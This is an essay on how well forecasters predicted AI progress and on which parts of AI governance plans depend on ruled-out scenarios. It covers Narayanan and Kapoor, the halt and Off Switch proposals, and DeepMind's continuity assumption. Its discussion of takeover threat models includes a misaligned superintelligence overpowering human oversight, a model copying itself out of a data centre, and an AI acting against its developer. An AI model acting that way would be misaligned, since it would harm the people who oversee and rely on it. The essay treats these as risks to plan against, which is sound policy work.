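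The institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so accuracy about the near future can't be used to decide whose views on long-term risk to trust. A larger test is due in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

### Forecasts a year or less ahead

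Another group of forecasters did much better over a shorter period. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast how capable AI would be at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best system reached 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which consists of open-ended machine learning problems, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The forecasts were somewhat too high on a software engineering test (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and too low on a test of everyday computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual). The only bad miss among the five tests was in cybersecurity (62% forecast, 82% actual).

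This is good evidence that people can forecast AI test scores, at least over one year. It does not refute the tournament's result, which covered up to three years and a different kind of forecaster. The one-year forecasts came from people recruited mainly through an AI newsletter and social media, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Some had probably seen early results from OpenAI's o3 system, which had already raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

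The same people were less accurate about events outside the tests. They expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the total was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

One of their mistakes shows how people can wrongly rule out an event by overlooking one way it could happen. The survey asked whether OpenAI would move from "medium" to "high" in its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The median forecast was 30%, and the rating did rise. Many respondents had argued that models would struggle to devise truly new threats, and Epoch AI's reviewer thinks they were right about that. But OpenAI's definition also allowed a "high" rating if a model could give meaningful help to someone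 with only basic training, and OpenAI raised the rating on that basis.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a large panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing. That matched the forecast for 2030, but a reader noted that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them.

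In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' median rose from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Neither median ruled out a higher score, but a planner who had ruled out scores well above the opening median would have had to revise the plan within weeks.

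### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports forecasts of whether AI would solve one of the other six or substantially help to solve it. Many mathematicians thought this was a remote prospect. The median expert on the panel gave it a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2027, a quarter of the experts gave 3% or less and another quarter gave 20% or more.

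The institute ran this survey from 18 August to 15 September 2025. Less than a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents proved that a smoothly flowing fluid can develop a point of infinite speed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that they took 88 hours, and that another AI model then put the proof into a form a computer could check.

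The second result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified the proof on 21 November after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed it with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

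The panel gave this a 10% chance, so it had not ruled it out. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single occurrence does not show that the estimate was wrong. The result counts more heavily against the experts who gave 3% or less, and against any planner who rounded the panel's 10% down to zero.

Many sceptics based their low forecasts on the base rate of one solution in 25 years. Others thought that the problems required deep creativity, which existing AI lacked. One mathematician on the panel wrote that current AI did not seem able to do such creative work "at all". Both reasons were weak once AI was also being used on the problems. The base rate reflected only what human mathematicians had managed, and the argument from creativity rested on nobody being able to see how AI systems would do such work.

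Failed attempts by earlier AI systems were not much better evidence. According to Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*, an Anthropic team had already prompted Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude quickly gave up and worked on a similar-sounding question instead. Someone could have taken this as a reason to rule out a proof, but the November result would soon have shown otherwise.

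Some sceptics had a much stronger argument, based on the question's rules rather than AI's abilities. Under the panel's question, a solution counts only if the Clay Institute reports it. According to MathWorld's summary of the institute's rules, the institute considers a proof for the prize only after it has been in print for at least two years and has won general acceptance among mathematicians. If the panel's organisers wait for that decision, neither proof can count by the end of 2027. The official answer for that year could then be "no", even though AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

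The superforecaster Dan Mayland relied on this rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gives 2% for 2027 and says "I've pretty much ruled this out", but gives 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. The increase mostly reflects the waiting period. A planner who saw only the 2% could easily have concluded that Mayland thought AI was nowhere near solving such a problem, when he thought it might well be close.

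The Navier–Stokes result raises a similar difficulty. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI will not claim the prize, and questions whether the proof fits the Clay Institute's formulation, because the proof applies an outside force to the fluid. According to Quanta Magazine, the prize problem allows such a force if it is smooth, as OpenAI's is. This question does not affect the Riemann proof.

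The panel's organisers first reported a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of panellists would choose that description in 2030. They changed the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). A plan that depends on what will happen should not rely on a forecast of what experts will later say.

An earlier exclusion about the same prize problems was correct for its stated period. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question by clearthis and Caracoa on the forecasting site Metaculus, had a deadline at the end of June 2025. The combined estimate of 73 people was 1%, and no AI solved one by then. The exclusion would have failed if someone had extended it by fifteen months without asking again. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which requires an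 AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof, shows a median date of December 2035, based on forecasts from only 17 people.

The Riemann proof, like Rutherford's remark, is a selected case. It attracts attention because it came as a surprise, but the panel made forecasts on many other subjects, including the share of new drug sales that would come from drugs discovered with AI, the share of American electricity that AI would use, and the share of hired rides that driverless cars would provide. The earliest deadlines for those three fall at the end of 2027, so nobody can yet say how often the panel's low probabilities have been too low.

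## Finding which parts of a plan depend on an exclusion

Some exclusions about AI will turn out to be wrong, and planners can't tell which ones from the record of past forecasts. They can still work out how much they would lose if a given exclusion were wrong. Often only a small part of a plan depends on an exclusion, and the rest would be worth doing either way.

### Assumption-based planning

Assumption-based planning is a method for finding which parts of a plan depend on an exclusion. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed it for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when most of the Army's plans were written for an enemy it no longer faced. Planners start with a written plan and look for the ways it could fail.

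Suppose a government plans a testing agency that will examine every new advanced AI model for three months before its developer may release it. The planners first list the plan's assumptions. The document will state some of them, such as that developers will report their new models. The planners can find the unstated ones by looking at what the plan leaves out. The plan covers only models awaiting release, so it assumes that a model can do no great harm while its developer uses it privately. It also has no procedure for a developer that builds a far more capable model while the agency is still testing the last one, so it assumes there will be no fast takeoff, here meaning one that takes less than three months.

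Next, the planners mark the load-bearing assumptions, whose failure would force a major change in the plan. Separately, they mark the assumptions that could fail during the plan's lifetime. Only assumptions with both marks need attention. The agency needs electricity, for example, but the grid is unlikely to be down for long. The planners may also assume that the agency will fill all its posts by March, which could easily be wrong without doing much harm. The assumption about fast takeoff needs attention because it is load-bearing and could fail.

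Planners can deal with such an assumption in three ways. They can choose a signpost, a measurement they watch for signs that the assumption is failing, such as the time between major models. They can take a shaping action, which makes the assumption more likely to hold. For example, the government could limit how much of a developer's research its AI systems may do. They can also hedge by acting now to limit the damage if the assumption fails. For example, the government could pass a law that lets the agency suspend a developer's work within a day, and train staff to use that power.

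Shaping works only when people can influence whether the assumption is true. No government can make present training methods incapable of producing superintelligence, so a plan that assumes they are incapable can use only signposts and hedges. A signpost helps only if there is time to act after it changes. A fast takeoff is by definition too quick for institutions to respond, so a plan that rules one out needs a hedge prepared in advance.

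To find which parts of a plan depend on a claim, planners can ask whether they would change each action or omission if the claim were false. They should check each one separately, because a claim may support one and have no bearing on another. If they would leave an item unchanged, it does not depend on the claim. But if they would leave it unchanged because nothing would help, they have set the scenario aside for practical reasons and should say so.

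An action can also remain worth taking in an excluded scenario but no longer be enough. Whistleblower protection would be useful in a fast takeoff, but a government that had little else would be in serious trouble. Planners should therefore ask whether each action would still be worth taking, and then whether those that are would be enough together.

### The argument of "AI as Normal Technology"

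Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rule out a fast takeoff in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people kept control of them. They describe a future in which AI is much more advanced than today, but because they reject fast takeoff, they do not think it "necessary or useful to envision a world further ahead". They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

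Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has to pass through several stages before it transforms the economy, and that there are "speed limits" at every stage. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people adopt the products, and organisations change how they work to make full use of them.

Safety is one reason for organisations to be cautious about newer methods. A tool for detecting sepsis, made by the company Epic, looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. Earlier work listed about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour to help make decisions about them, such as whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Most of this software used statistical techniques that were decades old.

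Organisations also change slowly. Electricity did little to raise measured productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Having to learn in the real world also limits how fast AI can improve. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but this took more than two decades because developers could expand road tests only as fast as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits in medicine and economic policy, where new knowledge often requires experiments on people.

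Most of these limits would remain even if AI laboratories made very rapid progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that methods may improve suddenly, and even that AI might improve its own methods without bound, although they think it more likely that AI will gradually take over more of the research. So they allow for a jump in what AI can do, but rule out that it would suddenly transform the economy. They base this on a series of bottlenecks and a base rate from electricity, computers and the internet.

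Many readers of *AI as Normal Technology* seem to have missed that its theory is about how slowly organisations change, so how good or bad one model is provides poor evidence for or against it. Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) called the surge strange and asked how reliable people's evidence could be if one product changed their minds.

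### Which of its policies depend on ruling out a fast takeoff

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means acting now to limit the harm from shocks that nobody can foresee. They sort the policies for achieving it into four groups:

- **Protecting society in general**, for example by supporting a free press and fair labour markets.
- **Building the capacity to respond**, through research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, and international cooperation.
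- **Direct protections**, such as early warning systems, defences against known risks, compulsory reports of harmful incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers.
- **Spreading AI and control over it**, through more competition, open models that anyone can download and run, wide access to AI for defenders, and several regulators instead of one.

They call the first three groups of policies "no regret" because these should help whatever happens with AI. They admit that spreading AI more widely could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

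If a government came to believe that a fast takeoff is possible after all, it would still want the no-regret policies, and would probably want early warning and technical expertise more urgently. But it would not want the most capable models to be available for anyone to download.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly address this by advising governments to spread AI cautiously for now, and to be readier to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. This could work well in a slow takeoff, because governments could stop the release of open models while they were still fairly weak. In a takeoff of a few months, companies might release a dangerous model before any government reacted. A government can merge its regulators or forbid new releases, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Open release is therefore the part of the plan that depends most on the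 exclusion being true.

The exclusion also supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case against nonproliferation policies, which limit who can obtain powerful AI through measures such as export controls, licences and bans on open models. They write that if future AI is a superintelligence, nonproliferation seems appealing and is "possibly even a necessary" step.

Their other objections would apply at any speed of takeoff. The knowledge needed to build capable AI is already widespread, and training costs keep falling, so limits would be hard to enforce. If everyone relies on a few models, one flaw can affect everyone, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The policy could also fail if someone leaked a single model. In a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, now also named *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan also compared AI with nuclear weapons. Nonproliferation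 has partly worked for nuclear weapons because they require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI, and think rival states can match the leading systems within months.

If these objections are right, nonproliferation would work badly in a fast takeoff too. But a government that feared a fast takeoff might accept a costly policy that doesn't fully stop proliferation just to gain a few months, while a government that expected decades of gradual change would have little reason to.

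Among the policies, only spreading AI more widely and rejecting nonproliferation depend on ruling out a fast takeoff, and rejecting nonproliferation depends on it only partly. Narayanan and Kapoor's decision not to look further ahead depends on it entirely. Readers can easily think the exclusion supports more than this. Narayanan and Kapoor want transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection now, which would normally require new laws or regulations. But a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, takes the essay to mean that new AI safety laws against catastrophic harm from AGI would be premature.

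### Critics, and the authors' statements in 2026

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to enter a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years. In a reply to the essay, it argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users of AI, while the boldest users will set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a tool for detecting sepsis, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. The adopters who matter most in the scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies can use their newest models for research immediately, and if this produced a superintelligence, they could use it to overcome the remaining obstacles.

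The AI Futures Project also doubts that there are fixed limits on how fast AI can learn. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the group concludes that self-driving cars took decades because today's AI needs far more data than people do. It sees no reason why future AI would need that much.

The disagreement is largely about whether AI has to be widely adopted before it can become dangerous. In their May 2026 statement, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that slow adoption supports their view of the labour market, but that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well societies prepare.

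An AI system acting against its developer's wishes might not have to wait either. To guard against this, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on organisations, which they expect to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. Their plan therefore depends on at least two more assumptions, that defences will keep up with attacks and that organisations will be careful. Neither follows from the claim that the economy will change slowly. The AI Futures Project disputes the second with the example of Grok, a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. Its owner took it offline only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it questions.

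In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by AI improving itself. The keynote is more helpful to planners than the original essay because it is more explicit about the assumption they need to watch.

Narayanan takes self-improvement seriously but gives several reasons not to worry much about it. A company might claim to have achieved it after only automating the search for better settings. AI is still much better at tasks whose results can be checked than at creative ones. The hardest part of developing a medical treatment happens outside the laboratory, in clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years.

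Four months later, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. This weakens the argument about creativity only somewhat, because a computer can check a proof. The argument about clinical trials is stronger. It gives good reason to expect cures to arrive slowly, but little reason to expect the same of harms, because an attack on a power grid doesn't require a trial.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if research might show that the true risk is zero. They include catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent. The AI Futures Project takes this as advice to give such risks low priority, though it acknowledges that Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly say so. It objects that great uncertainty about a danger doesn't justify acting as if we were certain to be safe. Its main example is early March 2020,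 when some people thought a COVID-19 pandemic was too speculative to worry about. One famous case proves little, and the AI Futures Project also mentions the comet scare of 1910, which came to nothing. But the objection is sound without the example, and it applies to any planner who assumes something won't happen because its risk can't be estimated.

The AI Futures Project could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to give a date for whatever comes after the world they describe. It guessed from the comparison with the Industrial Revolution that they might mean 50 to 100 years, and replied that some precautions would be worthwhile even on that timescale. People now wish, for example, that doctors had prescribed antibiotics more sparingly decades ago. This kind of argument is hard to settle when an exclusion has no end date.

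The two groups are closer on policy than one might expect, and the AI Futures Project remarks that it risks "converging" with its opponents. This is partly because few of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies depend on the speed of takeoff. For example, people who disagree completely about takeoff can still support whistleblower protection.

### The exclusion behind proposals for a halt

People who want to halt the development of superintelligence also rely on an exclusion. They claim that researchers using current methods will not solve alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend, before someone builds a superintelligence.

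Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue for this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They propose a treaty that would forbid states to develop superintelligence or to allow work that materially advances towards it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, divide the book's argument into four claims, all of which have to be true:

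1. Current techniques can produce superintelligence.
2. Systems built with these techniques will not be aligned with human survival.
3. A misaligned superintelligence would overpower human oversight.
4. The first lethal failure would be final, so nobody could learn from it.

The case for the treaty also depends on the claims that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that states must adopt it now. Barrett and colleagues think the book defends these two claims much less fully.

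If researchers could solve alignment in time, the second claim in the list would be false, and the argument for the treaty would fail. A treaty might still be useful against terrorists or an arms race, but that would be a different argument. Barrett and colleagues point out that the book's framing leaves out catastrophes caused by less capable AI, for example through human malice.

The test also shows that the treaty covers more than the argument does. The argument is about current training techniques, and Barrett and colleagues note that it does not consider others that might produce safer systems. But the treaty forbids superintelligence "by any means". If a safer technique appeared, supporters would presumably want a way to permit it, so a state that thinks this possible should ask for a provision allowing it before signing.

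The plan in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a report by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, would hold up better if an exclusion proved wrong. Barnett and Scher also favour a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI, possibly for decades, because they think alignment might take that long. But they mainly call for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Governments could build it without deciding to use it. In assumption-based planning, it is a hedge for anyone who assumes that AI development can safely continue.

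Barnett and Scher also make the method easy to apply, because an appendix lists the assumptions that would affect their predictions and plans if they proved substantially wrong. The difficulty of alignment is one of these. They also assume that:

- states can agree on a long halt and enforce it;
- AI will go from around human level to superhuman in less than a decade;
- defensive technology will often be inadequate against attacks that use AI, especially biological ones;
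- it would be about equally bad for the United States or China to build superintelligence first, because the system would probably be misaligned in either case.

If alignment could be solved in time, this last assumption would fail as well. Who won the race would then matter a great deal, and an American national project to build superintelligence, which Barnett and Scher consider reckless, would be easier to defend, though it could still start a war. The long halt would lose its main justification, but the Off Switch would keep some of its value because governments could use it against terrorism and the spread of dangerous abilities. Barnett and Scher think people who do not share their fears about alignment should support it too.

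Barnett and Scher may be too optimistic about that. The remaining uses of the Off Switch depend heavily on their assumption that defences will often be inadequate, and Narayanan and Kapoor are much more hopeful about defence. They would probably also regard worldwide control of AI chips and projects as a form of nonproliferation that concentrates power in the same way. Barnett and Scher acknowledge some risk that governments would abuse an Off Switch for authoritarian ends, but they think careful design and enforcement by many states could reduce it. The Off Switch would therefore still have a purpose if alignment turned out to be solvable in time, but it is not a no-regret policy.

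Supporters of a halt who insist that alignment will not be solved in time are relying on a stronger claim than they need. Barnett and Scher write that humanity should not build AI that could cause extinction until it has "justified confidence in a positive outcome". This rule supports a halt as long as nobody has good reason to be confident of solving alignment in time, which is much easier to show than that nobody will solve it. Someone who gives researchers a 70% chance of success could still favour a halt, because a 30% chance of extinction is enormous.

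| Plan | Exclusion | What depends on it | What survives without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor) | There will be no fast takeoff | Open models and other ways of spreading AI; part of the case against nonproliferation; the decision to look no further ahead | The no-regret policies; the objections that nonproliferation is hard to enforce and easily broken |
| The treaty proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares | Current methods will not solve alignment in time | The ban on superintelligence and on work towards it | Very little, unless supporters make a separate case based on other dangers |
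| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher) | Current methods will not solve alignment in time | The long halt; the view that it hardly matters who wins a race | The Off Switch, as protection against terrorism and the spread of dangerous abilities |

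## Checking the claim that AI abilities will not jump

Google DeepMind states what its safety plan rules out more exactly than most developers do, which makes its claim a good one to check. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) assumes that general AI abilities will grow "fairly smoothly and predictably" with computing power, research effort and data, with no large jumps relative to those inputs. The paper calls this approximate continuity. The assumption doesn't limit how fast abilities may grow in calendar time.

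Google DeepMind relies on this claim in two ways. It expects to test its safety methods on each generation of AI and find the mistakes before they become disastrous. It also designs those methods only for abilities that could plausibly appear over the next few steps of scaling, and leaves arbitrarily capable systems for later. For example, if the trend suggests that models will soon be able to copy themselves out of a data centre, developers can strengthen the barriers in advance.

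Progress does not have to be perfectly smooth for this to work. Google DeepMind can accept sudden improvements under three conditions:

- **Not too large.** A model does not go in one step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably.
- **Not too frequent.** Surprises are rare enough for a developer to deal with each one at reasonable expense.
- **Not too general.** The improvement is confined to a narrow ability, so that the model probably still lacks other skills that a real attack would require.

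Google DeepMind gives a rough number only for the first condition. It treats a jump from chance-level performance to above 90% on a task as the kind that would matter most. A planner who adopts the assumption has to decide what "too frequent" and "too general" mean.

### Jumps in the history of technology

Google DeepMind first cites the base rate of jumps in technology and offers an argument to explain it. When thousands of researchers work on a technology, they split it into many smaller problems. If all the problems need solving, a breakthrough on one still leaves progress limited by the others. If progress on one can substitute for progress on another, total progress is the sum of many contributions, whose ups and downs partly cancel. With 100 equal and independent contributions, the total varies only a tenth as much, relative to its size, as each contribution does. This averaging depends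 heavily on the contributions being independent, so it would not smooth out the effect of a single idea that improved every part of AI at once.

The base rate comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), which examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. If a metric had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, the investigation counted a jump of 95 years, because 100 years of progress had happened in five. It found 88 jumps of at least ten years, including 39 of at least a century. Many of these came from sparse or noisy data. Only ten events caused a jump of a century or more that clearly broke with an established trend, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and nuclear weapons.

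AI Impacts (2019) was looking for jumps, so its sample can't show how often they normally occur. It gathered about ninety suggestions, many from the public, had not finished investigating about fifty of them, and followed no formal procedure in choosing cases. Of the trends it studied, 32% had at least one large, clear jump, which is at best a loose upper limit for technology in general. A separate survey of 50 technologies, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 and guessed that about four would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. A reader replied that even four might be too many.

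Google DeepMind concludes from AI Impacts' work that the chance of a jump in AI is relatively low. But Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, wrote that large jumps are "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, clear jump, or about 1% per decade, yet such jumps accounted for 14% of total progress in the trends.

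The kinds of trend that jumped are more favorable to Google DeepMind's claim. Of the 38 trends, 16 measured features of products, such as the size of ships, and averaged 4.6 jumps each. The other 22 averaged 0.7. Six trends measured how well a product did its main job, and they had two jumps between them, neither as large as a century of progress at the previous rate. General ability is much closer to AI's main job than to an incidental feature. But six trends are very few, and only two of the 38 concerned AI (chess and image recognition).

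A more serious problem is that AI Impacts counted only jumps of ten years or more. Training computation grows about fourfold a year, so ten years of progress corresponds to a millionfold increase. AI Impacts would not have counted a five-year jump, which could easily defeat a plan that relies on testing each generation before the next. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, was a few years ahead of its trend, so it does not count either. The rarity of hundred-year jumps is weak evidence about the much smaller jumps that could defeat such a plan.

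The base rate may also be too high for Google DeepMind's purposes, because AI Impacts measured progress against time rather than inputs. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had previously spent on explosives research. Part of the jump from nuclear weapons therefore reflects a jump in spending, which is consistent with approximate continuity.

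### Broad tests, single tasks and emergence

Google DeepMind's second reason is that researchers can predict a model's average score over many tasks. It cites three studies from 2024. David Owen extrapolated scores on broad tests to models with ten times the training computation, and was off by at most 20 percentage points. Samir Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of that model's computation. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that three underlying factors explained most of the differences between models on eight standard tests. The main factor, which looks something like general competence, rose smoothly over a 100,000-fold range of computation.

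These results are good evidence against large general jumps in the models of that period. They are weaker evidence that developers can predict abilities far in advance. If computation grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, and a prediction over that time that is wrong by 20 points could mean expecting a model to usually fail at a dangerous task when it usually succeeds. The studies also predate most of the progress from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

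Performance on single tasks is less predictable. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Google DeepMind's third ground is that dramatic leaps are rare. It searched this literature and found that most reported leaps were of 50 points or less, and only a few went from chance to above 90%. One was GPT-3's score on a set of mathematical word problems, and another was GPT-4's on Hindsight Neglect, a task that researchers had chosen because language models did badly on it. Both leaps came with at least a roughly tenfold increase in training computation, which is unusual between one model and the next. Ruan and colleagues later showed that they could predict abilities that Wei's group had called emergent. Some of the apparent suddenness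 came from testing as few as five models across an enormous range of sizes.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that most emergence is an artefact of measurement. The tests in question usually gave credit only for a completely correct answer. Suppose an answer has ten parts, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each part right:

| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of getting all ten right |
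|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Going from 50% to 80% on each part is a big improvement, but it barely shows in the final score. Going from 90% to 99% raises the final score from 35% to 90%. A researcher who sees only the right-hand column will think the ability appeared suddenly. Schaeffer's group found the curves became smoother when they gave credit for partly correct answers.

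Google DeepMind doubts, with good reason, that this helps its case much, because people usually care about the whole task. An attacker whose plan has ten steps needs all ten to work, so the right-hand column is the one that matters to that attacker. Google DeepMind also suspects some hindsight, since researchers may identify the smooth measure only after the leap has happened. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) still treats the dispute as unresolved, although it describes the overall trend as "steady rather than sudden". A planner can get some reassurance from a smooth measure that someone chose beforehand and used to predict success at the whole task, but not from one discovered afterwards, since it gives no warning.

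### Frontier models since 2025

More recent work covers the reasoning models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that took different tests on a single scale of ability. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This fits approximate continuity, although the trend tracks ability by release date rather than by inputs and, according to the paper, its pace may have changed in the past.

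Individual scores have moved in larger steps. OpenAI's o3 raised the best result on FrontierMath from about 2% to about 25%. This still meets Google DeepMind's first condition, because a model that fails three quarters of the problems is far from reliable. The Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify. Claude gave up when an Anthropic team first asked it to prove the hypothesis, and a later version found a proof with Levent Alpöge. Whether this was a jump depends on how the models in between would have done, and on how much more computation and human guidance the successful attempt used. Two attempts are too few to tell, just as five models were too few in the early work on emergence.

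*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) gives a reason to be less confident in the smooth trend. It models progress as the sum of two S-shaped curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. In its fit, improvement in base models began to slow just after OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. The paper predicts that abilities will soon level off unless there is another breakthrough as big as reasoning. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, so abilities have not levelled off yet, and the fit used few models. But the division into two curves could be right even if the forecast is wrong. A steady trend would then depend a good deal on the timing of breakthroughs, and a larger one could push abilities well above the trend.

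The clearest recent break in trend is in AI's ability to do AI research. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how efficiently models use computing power when they choose experiments, compared with human experts. This efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled every three months since then (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5 months).

This is probably not a jump that Google DeepMind's conditions rule out, because it is a change in the rate of growth and affects one kind of ability. The trend also bends when the researchers plot it against an index of general ability, which means that skill at choosing experiments pulled ahead of other skills. This does not show that any ability grew faster than its inputs, because an index of ability is not an input. The change is still worth taking seriously for two reasons. Grace found that 15 of AI Impacts' 38 trends had at some point changed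 pace sharply, and in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a jump. Better experiments also speed up the rest of AI research, so a narrow improvement here could lead to improvements in other abilities, which a narrow improvement at chess would not.

### Thresholds, new methods and late discoveries

Google DeepMind's fourth ground is that specific arguments for a future jump are weak. It relies partly on AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which reviews such arguments. One argument is that humans are vastly more successful than other apes despite little evolutionary time separating them, so a small improvement in a mind may have enormous effects. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for the things humans excel at, whereas developers are aiming at useful abilities directly and so should find the intermediate stages. Another argument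 is that intelligence may depend on one simple idea that somebody will suddenly discover. AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple things before, but jumps have been rare.

These replies are reasonable, but the exclusion still depends partly on nobody having found a convincing way for it to fail, which is weak support. AI Impacts considers the question open. When it wrote the page, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years, and it called the base rate "extremely low". It also said it would think jumps near AGI more likely if recent AI progress turned out to include a substantial jump on a measure that people had been trying to improve.

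The argument for jumps that Google DeepMind finds most convincing is that a model might gain many abilities at once when it crosses a threshold, such as reasoning coherently enough. Chain of thought, the technique of having a model write out its reasoning, shows a similar pattern because it helps only in models above a certain size. Google DeepMind answers that thresholds are common in technology but jumps are rare, so crossing a given threshold will probably have little effect.

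AI Impacts' own list gives some reason to doubt this, since thresholds caused several of the ten largest jumps. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, close to the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909, but it could not cross an ocean. Aeroplanes became faster over the next sixteen years, but they did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one had the range to do it. It crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner, though nothing about the aeroplane had improved suddenly. In 1957 intercontinental missiles broke the record for military payloads in much the same way. Following only that record would have given no warning, but Grace points out that someone who was tracking the progress of rockets could have predicted the jump.

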